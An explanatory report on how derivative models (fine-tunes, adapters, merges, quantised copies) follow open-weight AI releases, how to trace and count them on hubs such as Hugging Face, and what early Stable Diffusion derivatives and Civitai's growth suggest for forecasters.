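# Derivative models after open AI releases, and what they tell forecasters

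## What derivative models are and what a forecaster asks of them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware, alter it and publish the altered version. A model made from another model's weights is called a derivative, and the released model it derives from is called the base model.

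Most derivatives appear on hubs, websites where people publish and download models. The main ones are Hugging Face, which hosts models of all kinds, and Civitai, which specialises in image models. Hugging Face held more than three million public models by 1 December 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Many of these are reworked versions of other people's models. Hugging Face (2026) reported in its spring report on open models that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Much of these developers' work is compressing, adapting and republishing base models. A forecast about an open release that covers only the base model therefore leaves out a good part of what people will run.

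"Open" here refers only to a model's weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the definition of open source AI from the Open Source Initiative, which sets standards for open software. None included the data recipe that the definition requires. This hardly matters for making derivatives, since the finished weights are enough to start from. Some licences forbid commercial or sexual uses, but a model counts as open-weight whatever its licence terms.

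### Why release is permanent and modification is cheap

A developer that keeps its weights private and offers the model as an online service can still monitor use, cut off an abusive customer, update the safeguards or shut the model down after launch. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it, combine it with other models, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on, all without the developer knowing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than three million downloads a month, whose release OpenAI could not have reversed.

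Deleting a model's original page does little, because people can still obtain copies that others have stored or rehosted (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). When a hub removes a model from its listings, the count of derivatives falls, even if the model is still in use. Developers have more control before copies spread. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps and monitors uptake at each one.

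Training a frontier model from scratch can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the newsletter Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, which takes the figure from the same safety report. People who modify an open model avoid that cost because the base model already handles language or images. They need only enough extra data and computing power to shift its behaviour, and some kinds of derivative need no training at all.

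### The kinds of derivative

A fine-tune is a base model trained further on new data, such as medical questions or drawings in one style. In full fine-tuning, every parameter can change. If the base has weights θ₀, the fine-tune has weights θ₀ + Δθ, and the change Δθ contains as many numbers as θ₀. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning took 1.2 terabytes of graphics-card memory. Each finished version filled 350 gigabytes, so a hundred versions for a hundred tasks would fill about 35 terabytes.

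Their remedy was low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the best-known kind of adapter. An adapter is a small file of added parameters that changes a model's behaviour while the base weights stay fixed. To see how it works, take one layer of the network, which multiplies its input by a matrix W with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning would add to W a matrix of changes with d × k free entries. LoRA builds the change from two thin matrices instead:

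W′ = W + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is a small number such as 4. Training adjusts only B and A, which reduces the number of trainable parameters from d × k to r(d + k) (*Bayesian-LoRA*, 2026).

GPT-3's attention matrices, which govern how the model relates the words of a text to one another, each have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns. Full fine-tuning of one such matrix updates 12,288 × 12,288 = 150,994,944 parameters. With r = 4, LoRA trains 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304, which is 1,536 times fewer. Hu and colleagues adapted only two of the matrices in each layer, so the reduction over the whole model was larger, roughly 10,000-fold. The file stored for each version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so the base model and a hundred adapted versions take up about 354 gigabytes.

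This shortcut limits what training can change, because BA can only express changes of rank r or lower. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task rarely needs more, and their tests supported this. RoBERTa-large averaged 88.9 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, when they trained all 355 million parameters, and 89.0 when they trained 0.8 million with LoRA. An adapter is useless without its base model, but its maker can also add BA to W permanently and publish the full-size result. The same work can therefore appear on a hub as a small adapter or as what looks like an ordinary fine-tune.

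A merge combines the weights of two or more models, usually without further training. The simplest method is a weighted average of two parents, A and B:

θ_merge = λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B, with λ between 0 and 1

The person merging applies this formula to every parameter. With λ = 0.5, a weight of 0.2 in one parent and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4. The parents must have the same internal layout, so that each number in one has a counterpart in the other. In practice they are usually fine-tunes of the same base. In that case θ_A = θ₀ + Δ_A and θ_B = θ₀ + Δ_B, and the formula becomes θ₀ + λΔ_A + (1 − λ)Δ_B. The merged model keeps the full base weights and adds a scaled-down version of each parent's changes. Merging requires only arithmetic on files, with no training data. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* that merging is about 35 times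 more common among language models than among vision models.

A repackaged copy is the same model compressed, or converted to another file format, so that it runs on other hardware. Compression usually means quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file to about a quarter of its size but loses some accuracy. Hugging Face advises developers to put quantised versions in a separate repository linked to the original, including those in GGUF, a format popular for running language models on home computers. A model offered in six formats can therefore add six entries to its family, even though none of them involved new training. Developers publish such copies themselves. The *Collections* page for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, showed an 8-bit copy of a Qwen4 model within half an hour of the model's posting in early December 2026.

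A fork, a term from software development, is a copy of a model, or of the program that runs it, that is maintained separately and develops on its own. The term refers to who controls the copy, not to its weights, so a fork may begin as an exact duplicate and acquire its own fine-tunes and merges later. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation provides for four relations between a model and its base: fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantised version. It has no label for forks, so finding them means reading project histories.

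Linking each derivative to its parent produces a family tree, though only loosely, because a merged model has several parents. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped such trees across 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree starts from IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite had eighteen direct children, five fine-tunes and thirteen quantised copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants.

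### Descendants outside the tree

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student acquires abilities from the teacher but not its weights. Horwitz and colleagues link two models in their graph only if someone has transformed the weights of one into the other, so they don't link a student to its teacher.

A derivative model may well have learned from a model other than the one that supplied its weights. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, together with smaller models it had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's outputs. A family tree based on weights places these smaller models under Qwen and Llama, although their new reasoning skill came from R1. The model that supplies the outputs can even be closed, since the developer training on them needs only its answers. Counting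 by weights therefore misses some descendants of an influential release, and no hub has the data to show how many.

### What a forecaster wants to know

When a developer announces the next open release, the history of earlier ones could help with these questions:

- How soon will derivatives appear, and for how long will people keep making them?
- How many will there be by a given date?
- Of what kinds will they be?
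- What will some of them be able to do that the base model could not?
- What harm will they serve?

Upload dates on hubs help show when derivatives appear and how many there are, but the answers differ between a single model and a whole family. Hugging Face reports that interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average. Yet derivatives of the Qwen family arrived at a steady 180 to 210 a day through the first seven months of 2026, according to Hugging Face's summer report, which Constellation Research quotes. New Qwen releases kept replacing old ones, and people also kept building between launches.

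The mix of derivative types differs by field and has changed over time. Horwitz and colleagues found that quantised copies made up less than 0.15% of the vision models in their sample but were common among the language models. Adapters made up only about half of the derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 image model, but most of those of later models such as Flux and Llama 3.

New abilities and harms are harder to identify from a hub, because someone has to test the models or at least study their descriptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes in its second update that people have fine-tuned numerous open-weight models specifically to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards. This shows that such models are available, but not how much harm they cause, since a published model may have almost no users.

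### Making a question resolvable

"Will it spread fast?" is the question most people would ask about a new release, and no later event could settle it. One person means downloads and another means derivatives, and neither has said how many would be fast. A usable version needs a count, a date and a source. For the Qwen4 model mentioned above, it might run as follows:

Will at least 500 public models on Hugging Face have Qwen4-35B-A3B listed as their direct base model at noon UTC on 1 March 2027? The total includes fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised versions, but not Qwen's own uploads.

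Hugging Face lets users filter models by base, so anyone could check the answer on the day. The threshold of 500 is only an example. A forecaster who wants an informative question would set it near their median estimate, where yes and no look about equally likely.

The counts for Qwen show why the wording needs to be so precise. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if every model tagged "Qwen" was included. Its summer report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448. In the same month as that report, Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that the figure was above 300,000. A question about whether Qwen had passed 200,000 derivatives by August would have resolved "no" on Hugging Face's summer count and "yes" on Alibaba's.

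A forecast from a neighbouring subject also gave a date on which it could be checked, but it too left out a detail needed for a strict check. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, measured how many months open models trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests. He fitted a straight line to the shrinking gap, and the line reached zero around 3 December. He doubted the result because the average gap over eighteen separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. When the day came, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open model 93 days behind, so the straight-line forecast had failed. However, Raschka used a different version of the index, and a strict check would have required the original question to name the version.

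### Past releases as a reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to a new one. The forecaster uses how often the outcome occurred in that set as a starting estimate, then adjusts it for whatever is unusual about the new case. If fourteen of twenty comparable releases had reached 500 derivatives in the same number of days, the estimate would start at 70%.

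Open releases suit this method because each time a developer publishes weights, which it cannot recall, people apply the same few operations to them and upload the results to the same hubs. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families on Hugging Face all grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off. But those ten are in the sample because they succeeded. Of all public models on the site, 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, according to an account of the summer report in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. A forecaster should therefore choose the class by features visible on release day, such as the developer's standing or the model's size, since a forecaster who includes only famous past releases will predict that the next one will be famous too.

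The first reason to doubt any such class is that releases differ in size, licence and available tools. 华尔街见闻 reports that models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads of models whose size is known, and models above 100 billion for 1%. Much of that gap exists because developers release far more small models. When Hugging Face compared only the leading models in each size band, those with one to nine billion parameters had about four times the downloads of those above 100 billion. Size still matters in that comparison, but much less, and downloads are an imperfect guide to derivatives.

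Licences seem to restrain people less than their wording suggests. Laufer and colleagues found that the model with the most direct children in their data was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator with a non-commercial licence. They also found that the licence changed in about 15% of 320,065 parent–child pairs, mostly towards looser terms and sometimes in apparent breach of the original. Such data cannot show how many people read a strict licence and built on another model instead.

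Tools may be the most awkward difference, because they change over time. People who modified Stable Diffusion in 2022 had fewer ready-made programs for training adapters than people modifying image models do today, so a count from that year probably understates how many derivatives the same release would attract now. A forecaster can avoid some of this problem by using only recent releases, but will then have fewer cases.

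## Tracing parents and counting derivatives

To count the models that descend from an open release, a forecaster downloads the hub's records, looks for parent models that uploaders didn't list, decides which descendants to include, and checks how many of them anyone uses. Published totals for Alibaba's Qwen family range from 113,000 to 300,000, and the different dates of the counts explain only part of that gap.

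### Collecting the records

Hugging Face keeps a record of every public model that anyone can request through its API. The record includes the model's name, creation date, downloads, likes and tags. Some tags identify the parent model. For example, `base_model:finetune:Qwen/Qwen3-8B` means the uploader declared the model a fine-tune of Qwen3-8B. Other tags give the licence and languages.

Laufer and colleagues gathered these records for 1.86 million models. The interface lists at most 1,000 models at a time, so they requested the list page by page. They then made a separate request for each model card, the free-text page on which the uploader describes the model. The dataset took up about 10 gigabytes, but only 500 megabytes without the cards. Counting derivatives requires only the tags, so an ordinary laptop can handle it.

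Hugging Face began recording models' creation dates on 2 March 2022 and assigned that date to every model already on the site. A chart of uploads over time therefore has a false spike on that day, and forecasters cannot use the dates to measure how quickly people first built on older models. Stable Diffusion, LLaMA and their successors all came later, so the dates of their derivatives are accurate.

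Even with accurate dates, a list downloaded today shows only the models that exist today, with their current tags. Uploaders may have deleted some derivatives, or added a missing parent tag months after uploading, so the number of derivatives created by 1 June can still change after that date. Saving copies of the list at regular intervals solves this. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of about 1,500 leading open language models, describes a program that has recorded the site's public data every day since July 2025.

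### What the declared links show

Declared links are enough to draw family trees and see what changes from parent to child. Many large families are broad and shallow, with most models made directly from the same base. IBM's 147-model Granite tree has five generations, but some lines in other families run much longer, and a few reach nearly forty.

Laufer and colleagues measured how closely relatives resemble each other. They turned each model's record into a list of numbers, one per term, which reflected how often the term appears in that record and how rare it is in the others. If vᵢ and vⱼ are the lists for two models, their similarity is

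(vᵢ · vⱼ) / (|vᵢ| |vⱼ|)

The similarity score equals 1 when two records use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 when they have no terms in common. The comparison covered only fine-tunes. There were 191,072 parent–child pairs but almost 120 million sibling pairs, because a model with 500 children contributes 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 of them. The researchers therefore used random samples.

Relatives were more alike than random pairs, and siblings were more alike than parent and child, so children of the same parent must tend to change in the same direction. If each child's record were a copy of its parent's with a few entries changed at random, two siblings would differ by both sets of changes, while each would differ from the parent by only one.

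Part of this may be an artefact, because two siblings both have a tag naming their parent and the parent has no such tag. The pattern also appeared in the model cards, but software writes many of those from a template. The comparison covers only what uploaders wrote about their models and does not measure how similar the weights or behaviour are.

The drift towards looser licences is the clearest of these changes. Laufer and colleagues put the twenty most common licences in a single order, with mostly restrictive ones first, and 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. The first is the licence for Google's Gemma models, which requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same agreement, and restricts sexually explicit uses. Developers who drop it from a derivative most often switch to the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, neither of which restricts how people use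 the model. Some models under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence also have derivatives under MIT, which allows sale.

Laufer and colleagues take this as a sign that demand for openness outweighs fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could produce much the same pattern, since the uploader simply fills in the licence field. Either way, a derivative's licence tag is poor evidence of what its users may legally do.

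Language tags narrow from one generation to the next. Base models often list many languages, while their derivatives list one or a few, usually English. A derivative tagged as English may still write good French, because nobody has to test a model before choosing its language tags.

Derivatives are also less well documented than their parents. On average, a parent's model card is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have a card containing a phrase that shows it was generated by software. New abilities are harder to spot as a result, because the models furthest from the base tend to have the least informative cards.

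### Finding parents nobody declared

The parent tag is optional, and Hugging Face does not verify it. When the site had about 1.5 million models, Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% had a parent listed, leaving more than a million with none listed. Some of these were base models trained from scratch, and others were derivatives whose makers had left the field blank. It is impossible to tell from the records alone how many there were of each.

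The correction is simple if one knows the share of derivatives that declare their parent. Call that share s and the number of declared derivatives D. The true total is then

N = D / s

If a base model has 500 declared derivatives, the total number of derivatives (N) is 625 if the share that declare their parent (s) is 0.8, and 1,000 if s is 0.5. To estimate s, a forecaster could sample models that have the base's architecture but no parent tag, and test which of them descend from the base.

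Horwitz and colleagues want researchers to do this kind of work for every public model. They propose a single graph, the Model Atlas, in which each node is a model and each arrow is a change of weights that turned one model into another. Nodes would also hold details such as accuracy and licence, and arrows would hold the training data and settings. Their first version covers about 63,000 models in 28 separate clusters, roughly 4% of the models on the site at the time.

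Even a partial graph can help estimate missing information about models. One cluster, built around the language model Mistral 7B, contained 17,500 models, but only 300 had a score on a test of truthfulness. The average score of a model's nearest neighbours in the graph predicted its own score well.

Researchers disagree on how much documentation exists. Horwitz and colleagues report in one passage that over 50% of models lack a card and in another that over 60% do, whereas Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of a somewhat later and larger set. Growth in the number of models cannot account for the gap. Even on the 50% figure, the later set would need about half a million more models with cards than the earlier one, but the site had added only about 360,000 models between the two counts. The two groups probably counted different things as a card; the shortest card in the later dataset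 has 11 characters.

When the weights are available, they offer the most direct evidence of descent. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually moves them only a little, so a child stays closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. The usual measure is the square root of the summed squared differences:

d(A, B) = √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²

A program calculates the distance between every pair of models and picks the links that connect them all with the smallest total distance. Suppose a child lies 1 unit from the base, and a grandchild lies 1 unit from the child, at a right angle to the first step. The grandchild is then √2 ≈ 1.41 units from the base, so the program correctly links it to the child.

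This distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which of two models came first. An earlier method called MoTHer determines the direction from kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are among the weights. Upload dates on a hub are another clue, though someone may publish an older model after a newer one.

Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, tested weight distance on small family trees they had built. It found every link between parent and child, if we ignore which was which. Their own method, published in November 2026, is for cases where the weights are unavailable, such as models that a company offers only as an online service. The tester needs the probabilities a model assigns to given text, a set of examples for each task that any model in the family might have been trained on and, in the main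 experiments, the identity of the base model.

For each task, the method measures how much better model m predicts the correct answers than a possible parent f does. This difference, δ, is the gain in average log-probability per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The score for f as the parent of m is

s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

Here δ₁ and δ₂ are the largest and second-largest differences across the tasks, and δ_min is the smallest. The formula favors candidates that m differs from by exactly one task, as expected of a true parent.

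In an example with invented numbers, someone trains a base model on mathematics and then on translation. The final model has gained 0.5 on translation and nothing elsewhere compared with the mathematics model, which therefore scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 as a possible parent. It has gained 0.8 on mathematics and 0.5 on translation compared with the base model, which therefore scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The mathematics model has the higher score and is the actual parent. The program then chooses the tree with the highest total score.

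Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 trees of seven or nine models each. The method identified the right parent 74% of the time with the original training examples and 56% of the time with fresh examples of the same kind. A simpler variant scored 84% and 50%. Comparing only the models' outputs scored 62% and 51%, even though that method was told which model was the base. All of these results are well above random guessing, which would be right about 17% of the time in a seven-model tree. An outsider rarely has the training data, so the figures for fresh examples are the realistic ones.

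The method also assumes that no intermediate model is missing. On a public hub this will often be false, since people delete models, or fine-tune twice in private and publish only the second result. If the mathematics model in the example were missing, the translation model would look like a direct child of the base. The number of published descendants would still be right, but the tree would show too many direct children and too few generations. These trees also can't represent merges, because each model in them has a single parent.

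Inferring lineage also gets harder as the number of models grows, because seven models make 42 ordered pairs to compare and 100,000 make about 10 billion. For now, it is more useful for estimating how many derivatives a tag count misses than for replacing the tags. Forecasters can ignore undeclared derivatives when a question resolves on the tags.

### Choosing a counting rule

Qwen's derivative totals depend heavily on the counting rule. Hugging Face's March 2026 report repeated two totals from its February post, *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026), which dates them to mid-2025. Another comes from *hf derivatives monthly*, an undated table on the Hugging Face site that divides each organisation's derivatives by type.

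| Qwen total | Source | Date given | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 113,000 | Hugging Face | Mid-2025 | Models with Qwen as their base |
| Over 200,000 | Hugging Face | Mid-2025 | All model repositories tagged Qwen |
| 134,553 | *hf derivatives monthly* | None | Derivatives of 271 Qwen base models |
| 151,448 | Hugging Face, quoted by Constellation Research | August 2026 | Derivatives on Hugging Face |
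| Over 170,000 | Hugging Face, reported by 凤凰网 | November 2026 | Models built on Qwen |
| Over 300,000 | Alibaba, quoted by Fortune | August 2026 | Derivatives across the Qwen "ecosystem" |

The two August figures differ in coverage. CCPIT, China's trade-promotion council, gives 300,000 as the overall total and 151,448 as the number on Hugging Face alone. Much of the remainder is presumably on ModelScope, Alibaba's own hub. Some people upload the same model to both sites, so adding the two sites' totals would count those models twice. The larger figure is irrelevant to a question that resolves on Hugging Face.

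The remaining figures look like one series, which we can test with arithmetic. At the summer report's rate of 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, the total would have grown by 38,000 to 45,000 models in the 212 days to the end of July 2026. Subtracting that growth from 151,448 leaves 107,000 to 113,000 on 1 January 2026.

The count of 113,000 therefore fits the turn of the year much better than mid-2025. If the earlier date were right, Qwen would have gained almost no derivatives in the second half of 2025. Yet Lambert and Brand found that, throughout those months, Qwen accounted for at least 40% of new derivatives of the models they tracked. Either Hugging Face misdated the figure or it changed the rule between reports. Extending the same daily rate to the end of November gives 173,000 to 177,000, which agrees with "over 170,000". If the undated total of 134,553 follows the same rule, it would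 date from around the start of May 2026.

Totals for the same date can still differ widely, depending on how many generations of derivatives are counted. Granite has 18 direct children but 146 descendants. Counting later generations also matters when other people republish the base model. Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train copies of other developers' models, was the third-largest source of derivatives in the summer report. Someone who fine-tunes Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may name that copy as the parent, and a count of Qwen's direct children would then miss the fine-tuned model.

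*hf derivatives monthly* does not list Unsloth in its top twenty, so it must have treated such copies differently. Tracing every model back to its original base solves the problem but creates a smaller one, because a merge of two families counts toward both and the family totals add up to more than the number of models.

The count depends even more on which types of derivative are included. Of the 134,553 Qwen derivatives in that table, 94,320 (70%) are adapters. Another 28,908 are fine-tunes and 9,564 are quantised copies. Counting only fine-tunes would give about a fifth of the total. The table also shows zero merges for each of the twenty organisations, which cannot be right given how many merged language models exist. The merges were probably counted in another column or left out.

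A forecaster also has to distinguish a model family from a single release. The 271 Qwen base models in the table average about 500 derivatives each. The most popular ones probably have many times that number and most of the others far fewer, so the average is a poor guess for any particular new model.

Lambert and Brand designed their rule to measure new development. They count a derivative only if it meets three conditions:

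- Its declared parent is one of the roughly 1,500 language models they track.
- It has more than five lifetime downloads. Elsewhere they write "at least 5", which would admit slightly more models.
- It is not a conversion to a format for running models locally, such as GGUF or MLX, the format for Apple computers.

This removes abandoned uploads and stops popular small models from gaining credit for every new file format. But a fine-tune of an untracked fine-tune doesn't count, even if the original model was Qwen. New models also need time to reach the download threshold, so counts for the latest months will start low and rise later.

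Lambert and Brand's monthly figures have an odd jump in June 2024, which they attribute mostly to spam that passed the download threshold. Automated programs can download models too, so spam can easily reach five or six downloads. A forecaster who fitted a trend through that month would mistake spam for real interest in the models.

The best rule depends on the question. The ATOM filter suits questions about how many people are developing a model further. The GGUF copies it excludes matter most for questions about what people can run on their own computers. For a public forecast question, it may be wiser to use a cruder rule that anyone can check on the site, and to set the threshold to allow for the expected junk.

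### How much use lies behind a count

A model family's growth is hard to interpret without knowing how fast the whole hub is growing. The number of public models on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻. That is a net gain of about 2,500 models a day, of which Qwen derivatives made up roughly 8%. 凤凰网 reports about two million new repositories in the first ten months of the year, but that figure includes datasets and small applications. Treating it as a count of models would overstate the site's growth several times over.

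Few of these models get much use. As of the summer report, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories (about 44,000 of the site's 2.96 million models) accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. If derivatives follow the same pattern, a release with 500 of them might have about 70 with at least 200 downloads.

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied this concentration using Hugging Face's own download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million models had 97.6% of all downloads.

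Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the 2026 report. If 85.6% of 2.96 million models had fewer than 200 downloads, only about 426,000 had at least 200, half as many as a year earlier. A model's lifetime downloads cannot fall, so even if no model added since then had reached 200, the share with fewer than 200 would be only about 71%. Mass deletion seems unlikely, so the two reports must have counted downloads or models differently. The apparent rise in the share of models with few downloads, from just over half to 85.6%, is therefore not evidence that new models are less popular.

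Another widely repeated figure seems to have changed meaning when Hugging Face cited it. The company wrote in its spring report that the 200 most downloaded models had 49.6% of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues, whose research the report cites, give the same percentage for a larger group, the 2,875 different models that made the weekly top 200 at least once in 265 weeks. Their version is almost certainly the original. By their count, downloads are still very concentrated, but in thousands of models instead of hundreds.

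The concentration was once greater among developers too. Longpre and colleagues measured it with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares:

HHI = Σ sᵢ²

The concentration index is the sum of developers' squared shares of downloads, so four developers with a quarter each give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and a monopoly gives 1. The index was highest before late 2022, when the top 100 developers had over 90% of downloads. It fell sharply after Stable Diffusion's release, as hobbyists and online communities began publishing their own models.

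These comparisons depend on who gets credit for a download. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other developers' models for home computers, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. Longpre and colleagues also offer a version that credits such downloads to the base model's developer, which shows whose training people rely on. A forecaster interested in safeguards may want the count by account, which shows whose files people download, because the person who prepares a file decides what is in it.

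Downloads are a loose measure of use. Lambert and Brand count any request to the servers that hold a model's files as a download. A testing program that loads the same model a hundred times a day can add a hundred downloads under that definition, but only one under Longpre and colleagues' definition. Some old models get most of their downloads from such programs. The small language model OPT-125M, for instance, is still being downloaded because the developers of vLLM, a program for running models, use it in automatic tests. To limit this effect, Longpre and colleagues often count downloads only in a model's first year.

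The hub's figures also undercount use, because they leave out the millions of people a company can serve from a single download and the copies that cloud providers keep.

Size and age distort comparisons further. Lambert and Brand note that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. Their Relative Adoption Metric adjusts for this:

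RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

The score is D/C₁₀, where D is the number of downloads model m has t days after release and C₁₀ is the tenth-highest number at the same age among leading models in its size class b. After seven days, Qwen3.5-4B had about 166,000 downloads and the tenth-placed model of similar size had about 24,000, so Qwen's score was just under 7. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 19 at the same age, which was a stronger launch relative to its class. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent score for derivatives, though the same formula would work with derivative counts in place of downloads.

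Up to July 2025, their longer download series uses monthly data from Hugging Face with unusual spikes removed. From August 2025 on, it uses unfiltered daily records, so a sudden rise in that period may only be a spike that the earlier filter would have removed.

Likes on Hugging Face show attention, which is not the same as use. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, collected over 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the site according to 凤凰网. DeepSeek-R1 led the list of most-liked models in Hugging Face's spring report, but in May 2026 it had 24.8 million downloads, about an eighth as many as Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a small model that also reads images.

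Ranking models by their number of derivatives would produce yet another order. In Laufer and colleagues' data, the image generator FLUX.1-dev had the most models derived directly from it, while the most downloaded model was a small one that detects explicit pictures. A forecaster predicting derivatives should therefore use past derivative counts where possible, and treat early likes or downloads as weak supporting evidence.

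### Checking a published count

These questions will catch most of the problems with a published total:

- On what day did someone take the count, and does it fit the totals before and after it?
- Which hubs does it cover, and does a model on two of them count twice?
- Must a model name the base as its parent, or is any matching tag enough?
- Does it include only direct children or all descendants, and of one model or a whole family?
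- Which types does it include, and does it leave out the developer's own uploads?
- Is there a minimum number of downloads? If so, the most recent months will be too low.
- How many of the models have any real use, and did the definition of a download stay the same throughout?
- Could a stranger repeat the count and get the same number? If not, it can inform a forecast but should not settle one.

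## What followed the open image models, from Stable Diffusion to 2026

In August 2022, Stability AI and its research partners published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. Within weeks people were publishing modified versions. Some later releases attracted thousands of derivatives and others very few, so they give forecasters a first set of cases, though the early figures are patchy.

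### Stable Diffusion and the NovelAI leak

Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into numbers that steer the process. Greenberg (2025), in *Demystifying Flux Architecture*, notes that the model works on a compressed form of the image, which reduces the computation needed. He attributes the popularity of versions 1.0 to 1.5 to their open release, their versatility and how easily people could fine-tune them.

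Anime was among the first styles people added. Waifu Diffusion, a hobbyist fine-tune, was available by September 2022. NovelAI, a company that sells an AI story-writing service, launched its own anime model in early October, about six weeks after the public release of Stable Diffusion. But NovelAI had access to the base model before that release and described its changes as three months of work, so the six-week interval understates how long the work took. Estimates of the delay between a release and its derivatives need to account for who had the weights early.

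Besides training on new pictures, NovelAI changed how it prepared images and processed prompts. Stable Diffusion had been trained on square crops, which often cut off heads and feet, so NovelAI sorted its training images by shape and kept nearly all of each one. It raised the maximum prompt length from 75 tokens to 225. It also took the text encoder's output from the second-to-last layer instead of the last, which made the model better at applying each colour to the right object. In earlier tests, the red of a dress had tended to spread to a character's hair and eyes.

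Within days of the launch, someone broke into NovelAI's systems, and the weights of its image model spread through file-sharing networks. Hobbyists could then run a model the company had just begun to sell. Because the model was a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion, they could also merge it with other fine-tunes of the same base.

One exchange on Hugging Face shows how easily people lost track of the leaked weights. A user who wanted to keep them out of further fine-tuning asked the maker of an anime model whether it contained them. The maker replied that the leaked model was not the base but might have come in through a merge, though he couldn't confirm this because he had forgotten which models he had merged. He planned to build the next version on Waifu Diffusion alone, but thought remaking the current one would be expensive and, for now, a bit of a waste of time.

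Someone who kept perfect records could still have passed on leaked weights without knowing it. Suppose a person averages the leaked model with a clean fine-tune in equal parts, and others repeat the step with the result, each time adding another clean model. After k merges, the share of NovelAI's changes that remains is

(1/2)ᵏ

After three merges, NovelAI's weights make up 12.5% of the model. Further merges shrink that share but never bring it to zero. The person who does the third merge sees only the names of the two parent models, which look ordinary. NovelAI had not published the weights on a hub at the time, so the models' family tree had no proper entry for them.

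A newer technique might recover some of this history. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a program that takes a sample of a merged model's weights and estimates how much each parent contributed. If w is the merged sample and w₁, w₂ and so on are samples from possible parents, the program looks for the shares λᵢ that minimise

‖w − Σ λᵢwᵢ‖²

The method recovered each parent model's share in merges whose recipes are public. It works only if the true parents are among its candidates, and training after the merge would make the result less precise. Nobody seems to have used it to count NovelAI's descendants, so their number is unknown.

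### Civitai's growth

For the first three months, people shared their modified models mostly on Reddit and Discord. Justin Maier, a developer in Boise, Idaho, had made a model of each member of his family and wanted somewhere to browse other people's. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open software, dates the code repository for his site, Civitai, to 11 October 2022, days after the NovelAI leak. The leak may have prompted the project, but Maier doesn't mention it in his own account. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) confirms that the site opened in November.

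Civitai had 100,000 users by January 2023 and a million by March, Maier said in an interview reposted by AIPressRoom. By August it offered tens of thousands of modified models and drew an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). Reddit users quoted in the paper found Civitai easier to browse than Hugging Face because they could see at a glance what each model produced.

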